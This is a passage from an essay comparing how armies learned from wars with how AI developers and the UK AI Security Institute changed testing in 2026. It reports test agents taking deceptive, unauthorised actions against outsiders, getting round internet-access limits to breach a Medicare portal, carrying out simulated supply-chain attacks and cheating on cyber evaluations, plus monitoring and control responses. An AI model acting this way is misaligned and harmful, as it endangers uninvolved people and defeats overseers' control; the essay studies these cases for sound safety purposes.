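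This is the clearest recent case of a company's own tests stopping a release. The decision was probably easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month and still had new products to sell. It was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena. It is hard to say whether the same results would have stopped the model a year earlier. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long.

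More often, a worrying result changes the conditions of a release. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make biological weapons. Because of this uncertainty, it released the model with stricter safeguards, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous. A rule of acting on uncertainty is useful when tests are imprecise, because developers otherwise tend to treat an inconclusive result as permission to proceed.

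Anthropic made a different judgement in November 2026, when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biological threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and released the model. It had treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that already exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt matters more than his agreement, because a threshold gives warning only if testers can see a model approaching it. Anthropic also set the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results, so outsiders who disagreed could do little except argue.

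Government test results have had fewer visible effects. For example, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. OpenAI released the model in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the finding came early enough to influence the release or whether it led OpenAI to change any safeguards. The public may be unable to distinguish a company that quietly fixes a problem AISI reports from one that ignores the report.

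### What the White House accord adds

The day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed on four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check whether these controls work. An outside auditor is to check them again. An independent board committee is to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

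The signatories set no dates in September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in December. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI as a participant.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
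| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The most useful part of the accord is the route to the board, because an auditor who reports directly to independent directors can warn people who do not run the release schedule. The two OpenAI employees seem to have lacked such a route. Large developers already had safety teams and OpenAI already had a board committee, so the accord probably changes least at the companies that attracted the most attention and may matter more at those with weaker arrangements.

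Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release several models before the first audit report arrives. The promise to fix problems also doesn't require fixing them before release.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called it only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws, so the two sides could sign it while expecting different things to follow.

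### Whether testers should be able to block a release

Congress had been discussing stronger powers before the accord. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the day of the accord (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

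Senator Mark Warner then tried to advance his own AI safety bill, but a Republican objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

In October, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described principles from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, that would give federal testing a larger role. None of this had become law by early December.

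The main argument for a power to block releases is that the people who now decide have a strong interest in going ahead. A company that delays a model loses sales and may fall behind its competitors, and OpenAI's executives cited the release date when they rejected their employees' warnings. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. It would also help the testers earlier on, because a company that needed AISI's agreement would have good reason to supply the model in time and answer questions about it.

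Opponents can point to the tests' error rates. Suppose that two in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that testers catch nine in ten dangerous models but wrongly flag one in ten harmless ones. If they block every model they flag, they would block on average 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones, so only about 16 per cent of the blocked models would be dangerous. If they added a second, independent test with the same error rates and blocked only models that failed both, they would block about 1.6 dangerous models and one harmless one. About 62 per cent of the blocked models would then be dangerous, but the testers would miss nearly twice as many dangerous models as with one test.

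These numbers are invented, and two real tests would rarely be fully independent, but the example still suggests that a short hold while somebody repeats the test is easier to defend than a ban based on one result. Staff in the filter room similarly compared reports from several stations before passing on a track, but they had only minutes to do it.

AISI can say that it does not certify models partly because it has no power over their release. If it could block a model and chose not to, companies would present that as approval, and the public would probably blame AISI for any harm that followed. Testers might respond by blocking too many models. Companies might also become less open with testers, since anything they disclosed could delay a product. A legal right of access would help AISI obtain documents and models, but it would help less with the informal technical discussions that AISI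 relies on.

Testers are also poorly placed to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, or to judge how a delay would affect competition with China. Those are political choices, and in a democracy ministers should answer for them. This objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary hold. British radar operators could not order a squadron into the air, but their reports went to a controller who could, and who had to decide at once. Similarly, an institute's testers could have the power to trigger a hold of a few weeks, which a minister would then have to extend or lift, giving reasons.

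Power over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the agents were still being tested and the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only internally. Staff with standing orders to stop a run after a serious alert might have stopped this one on 27 June, before the break-in in July. Companies could grant that authority without waiting for Congress. Stopping a run by mistake would usually waste some computing time and cause a few days' delay, which is far less harmful than wrongly blocking a product.

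## External shocks

OpenAI and AISI tightened their rules for running tests in the summer of 2026, but only after agents under test had acted against outsiders. Armed forces also often reform after a disaster. The disaster may cause the reform or only permit it. A shock causes a change if it gives people an idea that nobody in the organisation had before. It permits a change if somebody already had the idea and the shock discredits their opponents or frees the money. Farrell and Terriff's point that a shock can discredit a military culture is compatible with either.

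Dated documents can often show whether a shock led an organisation to develop a new practice or only made it easier to adopt an existing one. If an army drafted the manual or an institute built the tool before the shock, the shock probably only made adoption easier. Speed is another clue, because an organisation that changes its rules within days of a shock is unlikely to have devised the new ones in that time.

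### A war that everyone watched

An external shock does not determine what institutions learn from it. European armies sent observers to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, who reported on trenches, machine guns and artillery firing from behind cover at targets the gunners could not see. The armies did little with these reports, according to the Modern War Institute, which draws on a 2006 chapter by the retired British general Jonathan Bailey. One French study concluded that even the bravest troops could hardly break through a well-armed front. But Japan had won the war by attacking, so officers who already believed in the attack could cite its victory as proof.

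For years, the British artillery colonel John Headlam resisted evidence from other countries' armies that guns should fire from cover, and he helped block the practice in Britain. At Le Cateau on 26 August 1914, he commanded a division's guns and placed them within 200 metres of the infantry's front line. When two battery commanders moved their guns under cover, he ordered them back. The British lost the battle after eight hours of bombardment, though they were also outnumbered. Headlam accepted the lesson within months of seeing the evidence in his own army, and in 1915 he was among the officers who quickly modernised its artillery methods.

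### Germany after 1918

The First World War gave all the major armies much the same evidence about tanks, aircraft and artillery. According to Murray, only two headquarters made a major effort to study it, Seeckt's in Germany and General Pershing's American headquarters in France. Pershing had won, so an army did not have to lose the war to study it seriously. Serious study did not guarantee reform, however, since Congress abolished the separate American tank corps in 1920 and gave the tanks to the infantry.

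Seeckt ordered his studies in December 1919 and wanted short papers written while memories of the battlefield were fresh. Some of the army's most senior and experienced officers chaired the 57 committees. Meanwhile, the Treaty of Versailles was forcing him to cut an officer corps of nearly 20,000 to a few thousand. Seeckt chose who stayed, and he favoured officers of the General Staff, who had passed demanding examinations, over decorated front-line soldiers. The officers he kept were the most likely to take the committees' work seriously.

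The first result was a manual on combined arms, which the army issued in two parts in 1921 and 1923. It described how infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft should fight together, although the treaty allowed Germany no tanks or military aircraft. In January 1922 the army tried out motorised troops in the Harz mountains. Seeckt wrote afterwards that mobility could substitute for Germany's weak forces, but that much about how to use motor vehicles tactically was still unclear. He had the report sent to every staff for study. In the early 1930s two generals, Ludwig Beck and Werner von Fritsch, rewrote the main manual as *Truppenführung* ("Command of Troops"). Beck soon became chief of the General Staff and Fritsch commander of the army, so they could make sure officers followed it.

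Defeat probably explains why the Germans studied so thoroughly. It explains the content of their doctrine less well, because the committees built on experience with the small, independent assault groups that German infantry had already used in 1917 and 1918. Defeat also does little to explain when the armoured divisions appeared. The General Staff made Major Heinz Guderian responsible for armoured warfare in 1926, and he later worked closely with General Oswald Lutz, who directed the growth of the mechanised forces. The first three armoured divisions appeared only in October 1935, nearly seventeen years after the armistice and two years into Hitler's rearmament.

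By 1939, the German army no longer needed a defeat to make it look for its own faults. After beating Poland that year, it reviewed its performance and spent the winter retraining units that had done badly.

Murray points out that, despite its self-examination, the German army was not interested in the strategic lessons of the First World War and repeated nearly every strategic mistake in the Second. Many officers believed that politicians and revolutionaries at home had lost the war, so they had little reason to question their own strategy. The German case suggests that a defeat discredits only the practices that people are willing to blame for it.

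### How settled "blitzkrieg" was

*The Blitzkrieg Legend*, by the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, first published in German in 1995, argues that Germany had no settled doctrine of blitzkrieg, or quick victory through massed tanks and dive-bombers, in 1940. Popular accounts say Germany invented this doctrine in response to the trench deadlock of 1914–18, but the word was not an official term. Guderian and other commanders drove from the Meuse to the Channel faster than their superiors wanted, and the high command halted them more than once. Frieser argues that German leaders turned this partly improvised success into a plan only afterwards, and used it against the Soviet Union in 1941.

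Much of Murray's evidence fits this, though he uses the word "blitzkrieg" himself and traces German success to the studies of the 1920s. Armoured divisions made up less than a tenth of the German force in 1940. Infantry regiments with artillery support made the crucial crossings of the Meuse, and ordinary infantry divisions kept the French high command's attention on Belgium. Erwin Rommel was an infantryman until the end of 1939 and learned to command an armoured division within months, because the rules for tanks were close to those every German officer already knew.

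French and British officers thought they had faced something revolutionary in 1940, but few German officers agreed. The German army had a settled doctrine for combining arms and giving junior commanders freedom to act, and the defeat of 1918 can help explain it. But the army had no settled doctrine of blitzkrieg, meaning winning whole wars quickly with tanks, for that defeat to explain.

### France and the methodical battle

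France won the First World War but lost about 1.4 million soldiers, and its army wanted to fight the next war the same way with fewer losses. In its doctrine, known in English as the methodical battle, infantry and tanks advanced a kilometre or two with heavy artillery support, then stopped at a line fixed in advance while the guns prepared for the next stage. Senior commanders controlled the timetable so that no unit got ahead of the artillery protecting it. The method suited troops with limited training, but it depended on the enemy moving too slowly to disrupt the timetable.

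One explanation for the French doctrine of methodical battle is that it had worked in the First World War, and that after winning, French commanders could choose which evidence to consider. Their rapid offensives of 1914 and April 1917 had failed with terrible losses, whereas a carefully prepared attack at La Malmaison in October 1917 took its objectives. After the war, the French staff college studied the battles of 1918 closely, but according to Murray only those that supported the methodical battle. He quotes the historian Robert Doughty, who found that many officers thought the Spanish Civil War had also confirmed their doctrine. André Beaufre, a French officer, recalled that after General Maurice Gamelin restricted what officers could publish, "a profound silence reigned" until 1940.

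Kier's explanation starts with the French left, which wanted an army of citizens serving briefly. In 1928 parliament cut conscription to one year. French officers believed that men with so little training could hold fortifications but not attack. Kier argues that this belief was cultural, because officers elsewhere thought short-service troops could attack. France also had a strong reason to prefer an offensive doctrine, since it could otherwise do little to help its allies Poland and Czechoslovakia.

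The dates only partly support Kier. French war plans of the 1920s still included an advance into Germany, and they became defensive around the time of the one-year law. But France also withdrew its last occupation troops from the Rhineland in 1930, losing its starting point for an advance. A bigger problem for Kier is that the army had set out its methodical way of fighting in an instruction of 1921, when conscripts still served longer than a year. Parliament restored two-year service in 1935, and the new instruction of 1936 kept the method.

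The two explanations mostly address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The lessons of victory explain how French troops were to fight a battle, whether attacking or defending. Short service may help explain why France planned to begin the next war on the defensive. Germany also had short service when it reintroduced conscription in 1935, at first for one year, yet it still trained its army to attack. However, it built that army around 100,000 long-service professionals, and France had no equivalent.

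### Britain waits fourteen years

Britain did not hold its own formal inquiry into the lessons of the First World War until 1932, the date that AIM25's catalogue entry for General Walter Kirke's papers gives for his committee. His files include *Lessons of the war on the Western Front, 1915-1916* (1932), a 45-page typescript drawn from the official history, with sections on tactics, equipment, administration, training and readiness for war. The delay let the committee use a history that did not exist in 1919, but many of the officers who had fought the battles had retired by then, a problem Seeckt had hurried to avoid.

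An army can learn before it holds a formal inquiry. David French (2001), in *Doctrine and Organization in the British Army, 1919–1932*, finds that British doctrine developed continuously through the 1920s, and Searle, in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, judges British thinking on armour coherent and innovative until 1935. The army held no formal inquiry in those years, but its officers were revising manuals.

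Within weeks of the evacuation from Dunkirk in 1940, a British committee recommended that the army fight in brigades rather than in larger divisions. The army tried this in North Africa, where single brigades often proved too weak, and later went back to divisions. Defeat made the inquiry much faster, but the committee had only one short campaign to learn from.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI had its own shock in July 2026. It does not fully fit the definition of an external shock, because AISI had chosen the test conditions, but its staff had not expected anything so severe. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), testers were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. While trying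 to solve the challenge, some agents took deceptive and potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations unconnected with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 runs and found no evidence of resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. These percentages are shaky estimates of how the models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and what happened in one run sometimes affected others.

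General security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff declared an incident and stopped every run within an hour. Unlike Lieutenant Tyler in Hawaii, they had a good idea of what to do. AISI published its report about a week later and paused its riskiest cyber tests.

Seeckt's four questions, adapted by analogy to AI testing, are a convenient way to check how thorough AISI's report was. AISI did not organise the report around them.

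| Question | AISI's answer |
|---|---|
| What happened that nobody had planned for? | Agents acted against people outside the test |
| How well did earlier assumptions hold? | Badly: AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough |
| What new rules follow? | Staff must justify internet access, watch runs as they happen and limit in advance what an agent could do |
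| What remains unsolved? | When the agents understood that their actions were real, and how common such behaviour is elsewhere |

The second answer is the most useful to other testers. AISI had kept a judgement that was reasonable for weaker models as the models improved. It had also thought it did not need to tell agents not to deceive outsiders, because developers train models to behave well. Some test instructions were also wrong and led agents to believe they could not solve the task legitimately. But AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so better instructions would not have been enough.

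AISI had most of the means to prevent the incident before it happened. It had released tools for isolating agents in August 2025 and a test of whether agents could escape from such isolation in March 2026. In April it reported that an agent in a supposedly anonymous test environment had worked out which organisation was running the test. A week before the incident, it reported that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations. It already used detailed network controls in every kind of evaluation except cyber, but it had no system designed to monitor its cyber tests as they ran.

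The incident therefore seems to have allowed the change in internet access more than caused it. AISI already had the equipment, and it changed the rule that gave cyber tests open access by default. That rule had a serious rationale, since real attackers use the internet and a closed test may underestimate what a model could do for them. The incident made the downside of realistic testing much harder to ignore.

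By 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI had made its three promised changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and resumed most testing. It called this the first phase of the work. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, had warned in August that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. The live monitoring directly addresses that concern, but its value depends on how often it misses something, which only further tests can show.

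Experts drew different lessons from the incident, as armies did from the First World War. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who stressed the human decisions behind it: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried that models from several developers kept taking unauthorised routes, despite the companies' strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Mitchell's reading supports making test environments safer, while Hobbhahn's supports running more tests of how models behave.

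AISI acted on both. Its September simulations of supply-chain attacks closely resembled the most serious part of the incident and were probably a response to it. In October, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed to the incident, while arguing that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. Its inquiry was broader than the German one, which did not examine strategy. But AISI was investigating itself. It planned an outside review by METR, and the two had not yet agreed on its scope when AISI published its report.

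AISI's access to new models was also in doubt while it was repairing its tests. On 25 September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the two companies might not submit their next models, and that Anthropic had already declined once that month. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, which was apparently the reason. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had dropped the request. It is unclear whether the incident influenced either decision.

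### How other testers responded

Several organisations checked their own records that summer. Anthropic had found four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cyber tests, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but the partner's tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic scanned its past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR's (2026) first scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. After a shock at one organisation, searches like these let others check their earlier results with less effort than running new tests, though they can find only the kinds of behaviour that somebody has thought to look for.

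METR also had two security scares from human attackers. In March, thieves stole a key that gave paid access to public models, and in May somebody probed METR's systems for a way in. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both events as near-misses and spent more on security. An organisation can therefore change its practice without a disaster if it is willing to learn from a failed attack. A report from the defence think tank RUSI raised a similar concern about outside testers in general. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises the report's finding that arrangements for giving testers access to models vary enormously and follow no common framework.

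OpenAI's response is harder to attribute to a single shock. On 11 August, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company was tightening restrictions on testing its next model. A week later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack in the company's framework. OpenAI said it was securing its research environments and extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The framework already required safeguards during development for a model at that level, so OpenAI might have had to take some of these steps without any incident.

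### R1, Mythos Preview and the Medicare breach

Three other events, each different in kind from AISI's incident, alarmed governments or developers between January 2025 and September 2026. The first was a foreign competitor's advance, the second a jump in what models could do, and the third an intrusion into a government system.

| Event | Change in testing | Delay | Already in preparation? |
|---|---|---|---|
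| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | CAISI publishes tests of Chinese models | 8 months | Partly |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI runs cyber tests with much larger token budgets | Same month | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | CAISI signs new voluntary testing agreements | About a month | Partly |
| Australian Medicare breach, June 2026 | None that can clearly be traced to it | – | OpenAI tightened its tests before the breach became public |

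R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone could download, performed close to the best American models. It alarmed American politicians, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI published its first results about two months later. This fits Posen's theory well, since a rival's advance worried civilian leaders and they gave the testers a new task. The technical work was less new, since the institutes had jointly tested Llama 3.1, another downloadable model, before R1 came out. AISI also tests open models to follow how abilities spread, but R1's influence on that work is hard to establish. The new political concern influenced CAISI's measurement of Chinese political narratives more than any other part of the testing.

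Mythos Preview had the fastest effect on testing, mainly because AISI was ready for it. AISI already had two cyber ranges and evidence that models needed larger token budgets, so it could test the new model thoroughly in April. The shock seems to have caused little of this. But models soon completed both ranges, and the July test that went wrong was a trial of a new range, so AISI's need to replace tests that models could already complete probably helped cause its next shock.

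The effect in Washington was larger. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach after Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for public release. New voluntary agreements with CAISI followed, and the administration considered mandatory reviews. The American institute had signed its first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, so the new political support was for an existing procedure. By August the White House had also finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, weeks after agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials had probably started work on the tests before the breaches.

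More testing did not bring more openness. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on what leading models could do. CAISI and AISI still released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so the halt was not complete. But alarm about dangerous abilities can lead a government to test more while telling outsiders less, which makes mistakes in the tests harder to find.

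Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review before letting agents based on Mythos Preview work more widely within the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A day is too short to reproduce long agent tasks that span a network. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual release and continuous monitoring, with repeated decisions about whether to continue. That would be a change of doctrine in the sense used here, because it alters when testing happens, whereas a 24-hour review adds one more check to the existing sequence.

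The Medicare breach had the least visible effect on testing. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours examining public traces of this and related activity for *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026). They think the agents began with ordinary research on health and other statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation, and got round the limits on their internet access when they could not find what they needed.

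OpenAI announced its August restrictions before Australia heard about the breach, so public anger cannot have prompted them. OpenAI may have known earlier and acted partly for that reason, but the published record doesn't show whether it did. The Australian government's visible response was to plan new rules for AI companies rather than new tests. Because the government was told late, other testers also spent the summer revising their methods without knowing about the case. Majid and colleagues date the wider activity from March to September, so some of it may have continued after OpenAI announced its new safeguards.

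## When a change of doctrine does harm

AISI and OpenAI rewrote several of their testing rules within weeks in the summer of 2026, and it is too early to say whether every change was an improvement. New doctrines have sometimes made armed forces fight worse. Kendrick Kuo (2022) offers a theory of when this is likely in *Dangerous Changes*, an article in *International Security*.

Kuo compares the missions a government gives a military service with the money and people it provides. If only the missions grow or only the resources shrink, the service can usually try new methods while keeping the old ones. The danger comes when both happen at once. Politicians dislike giving up commitments or paying for a larger force, so a new weapon that seems to let a smaller force do more appeals to nearly everyone. Officers who fear that their service can no longer do its job become less sceptical of radical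 proposals. They interpret weak evidence favourably, hurry the change, and fund it by cutting older capabilities before anyone has shown that the new one can replace them.

In war, the service then finds that the new capability can't carry out its missions alone. The enemy exploits the loss of the older skills, and troops have to relearn them. This relearning makes the theory easier to test, because if a force fights better after undoing an innovation, the innovation was probably harming it.

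### Britain's all-tank brigades

Kuo's main case is the British Army. The empire grew from about a fifth of the world's land before 1914 to a quarter after the war, and in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 Britain guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium. But the army shrank from 3.5 million men at the armistice to 350,000 two years later. In August 1919 the Cabinet told the services to assume that there would be no great war for ten years, and it kept this assumption until 1932.

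Tanks seemed to offer a way out. Fuller claimed that one mechanised division would be worth at least four ordinary ones in a major war and almost any number in a small one. Liddell Hart expected tanks to take over most of the work of infantry and field artillery. General Milne, the army's professional head, was sympathetic, and in 1927 the army formed the Experimental Mechanised Force, the world's first fully mechanised brigade.

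The results should have worried its supporters. In 1927 the force failed to take a piece of high ground because an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same division, reinforced with some tanks, armoured cars, cavalry and artillery, held the force to a stalemate. Critics pointed out that even small anti-tank guns could destroy British tanks, which also often broke down. Milne still told the force in September 1927 that it was working on "absolutely the right lines". After the 1928 trials, Liddell Hart concluded that the force's main fault was having too many unarmoured vehicles.

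He had some reasonable objections to the exercises. Flags stood in for anti-tank guns, and he complained that they were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", whereas real guns were expensive. John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercises, admitted that he had planned those of 1928 to show the force's limitations. The army needed better trials, but the same shortage of money that made the all-tank idea attractive kept the army from running them. One experimental medium tank could cost more than a whole year's budget for tank experiments.

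The 1934 exercise made matters worse. George Lindsay wanted to combine tanks, infantry and artillery in one mechanised division, while Hobart wanted an independent tank brigade with few attachments. Lindsay's Mobile Force lost the exercise because of a rigged scenario and a poor plan. The Royal Tank Corps blamed his leadership, and Hobart's idea prevailed. A badly designed test had discredited the more cautious proposal. The last design for the British armoured division before the war included only one infantry battalion, though four later became standard.

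*Military Magic*, Kuo's doctoral dissertation, contrasts this with the German army's development of armour. Germany had fewer soldiers than Britain until the 1930s, but its army had one main task, defending and eventually restoring German power in Europe, and its politicians also wanted to escape the treaty limits. The army expected to rearm, so it had less need to believe that a new weapon could make up for small numbers. It considered resisting invasion by guerrilla war but dropped the idea after it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. When it adopted tanks, it trained infantry, gunners and engineers to fight alongside them.

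### The desert, 1941–42

Armies using the two methods fought each other in North Africa. All-tank attacks should have worked there if they were going to work anywhere. The British had more infantry, tanks and artillery than their opponents at the start of almost every battle. The open desert also suited fast tanks, and Hobart had trained the armoured division in Egypt.

| Battle | How the British fought | Result |
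|---|---|---|
| Battleaxe, June 1941 | Tanks attacked with little support | Failed to reach the besieged port of Tobruk; heavy tank losses |
| Crusader, November–December 1941 | A much larger force, with tanks scattered to protect the infantry | Relieved Tobruk, again with heavy tank losses |
| Gazala, May–June 1942 | Tanks fought without their infantry | Lost Tobruk and retreated into Egypt |
| First Alamein, July 1942 | Massed artillery in defence; poorly coordinated counterattacks | Stopped Rommel, but the counterattacks failed |
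| Alam Halfa, August–September 1942 | Tanks and anti-tank guns waited under cover, backed by massed artillery | Rommel withdrew |
| Second Alamein, October–November 1942 | A rehearsed attack by infantry and artillery, with tanks in support | Rommel retreated |

The Germans placed anti-tank guns well forward and lured British tanks onto them. The British had plenty of field guns that could have suppressed the anti-tank guns with shells, but the armoured divisions had left theirs in the rear with the infantry. The gunners had no standard method for supporting fast tanks. General William Gott, who commanded the 7th Armoured Division, observed that the Germans coordinated tanks, guns and infantry in every phase of a battle.

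The doctrine also weakened the infantry. British infantry had learned to rely on tanks for protection against enemy tanks, and in Operation Crusader they refused to move until the armoured battle had begun. At First Alamein they captured positions at night, but their supporting tanks and guns often failed to arrive, and German armour destroyed whole brigades at dawn.

Before Second Alamein, General Bernard Montgomery spent nearly two months retraining the army in methods that British soldiers had used in 1918. Artillery fired a barrage that moved forward just ahead of the infantry, who took a limited objective and held it against counterattack. Montgomery predicted a battle of 10 to 12 days and told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and there were 13,110 casualties.

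This sequence fits Kuo's theory well, but much else changed in those months. Rommel was short of fuel by the late summer, and the British received about 250 American Sherman tanks before Second Alamein. Until the end of June 1942, Rommel had also been reading intercepted reports from the American military attaché in Cairo, which told him a good deal about British plans. Better equipment and Rommel's loss of this source would have helped the British even if they had kept their old tactics. The critics of the 1920s had predicted how the British would lose their tanks, so the way they were lost is stronger evidence against the doctrine than the turn from defeat to victory.

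### Other explanations for the British failure

Kuo thinks a shortage of money alone does not explain the British mistake, because the Germans had less experience with tanks than the British, who had a well-regarded medium tank in the 1920s. By August 1939 Britain was also building more tanks a month than Germany. Technology cannot explain the difference either, since both armies worked with similar machines.

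Culture is harder to dismiss. Kuo argues that Britain's traditional reliance on sea power should have led to radical change in the navy, but the army changed radically instead. Kier claims that British officers valued drill and gentlemanly conduct over technical skill. Kuo replies that every head of the army between the wars accepted mechanisation, as did most cavalry officers once they saw that it would save their regiments. His reply answers the charge that British officers opposed tanks, but not that they failed to cooperate. General Claude Auchinleck, who commanded in the Middle East, complained that people thought of the Royal Armoured Corps as "an army within an army", which sounds like a cultural problem.

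The Royal Tank Corps also stood to gain from all-tank brigades, which gave its officers an independent command that they would have had to share in a mixed division. That interest could explain the enthusiasm for all-tank formations even if there had been no gap between missions and resources.

The timing is another problem for Kuo's argument. In 1937 and 1938 the government was planning to send few troops to the Continent, so one of the army's largest commitments was shrinking. Rearmament had also begun, though the army received less of the money than the other services. Yet the armoured division kept losing infantry and artillery in those years. Perhaps the all-tank idea no longer needed a crisis because its supporters had already built it into the army's manuals and organisation.

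The German comparison is also less clear-cut than it looks. Germany's army of 100,000 men faced France and Poland, so the gap between its task and its means was very wide. Kuo treats the gap as moderate partly because German officers expected it to be temporary, but their expectations are harder to measure than a budget. He regards only the British case as a direct test of his theory. The British evidence shows fairly convincingly that an innovation did harm, and less convincingly that the gap caused it.

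### The Air Corps without an opponent

The US Army Air Corps made a different mistake. Instructors at its Tactical School theorised that bombers flying high in daylight could bring down an enemy's "industrial web" by destroying a few carefully chosen targets. Murray points out that they designed this doctrine with no specific opponent in mind. The Air Corps could therefore assume an enemy with no serious air defences and no ability to adapt. The Navy's war games at Newport always had a specific opponent, so players had to consider what a particular fleet could do to them.

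The airmen based their picture of an industrial economy on the American one. Germany's economy had different strengths and weaknesses, so the airmen chose worse targets when the bombing began. German planners had studied the air war of 1914–18 closely and prepared for a wider range of work, including reconnaissance and support for ground troops.

Murray calls the American theories "largely unprovable" before combat. This is true of the claim that bombing could collapse an economy, but other air forces had already tested whether bombers could survive without escorts. German fighters had shot down about half of an unescorted British force in December 1939. American airmen judged such evidence irrelevant to them, with some reason, since their bombers flew higher and carried heavier guns. By 1940, in Murray's words, the doctrine "had become dogma". In August and October 1943, the Americans lost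 60 bombers in each of two operations against the German town of Schweinfurt, most with ten men aboard. Commanders did not accept what kind of war they were fighting until after the second operation.

It is less clear that this innovation was harmful overall. Murray also thinks the doctrine played a significant part in destroying the German war economy once commanders had adapted it. The Air Corps does not fit Kuo's theory especially well either, because its funding grew quickly from 1939. It failed by continuing to treat an untested assumption as settled after relevant evidence had arrived.

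### Why scholars missed such cases

Grissom noticed in his 2006 survey that scholars tacitly defined an innovation as a change that made a force significantly more effective. Few would have thought to study a harmful change as an innovation. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American forces and reported none. He attributed the forces' mistakes to failures to innovate.

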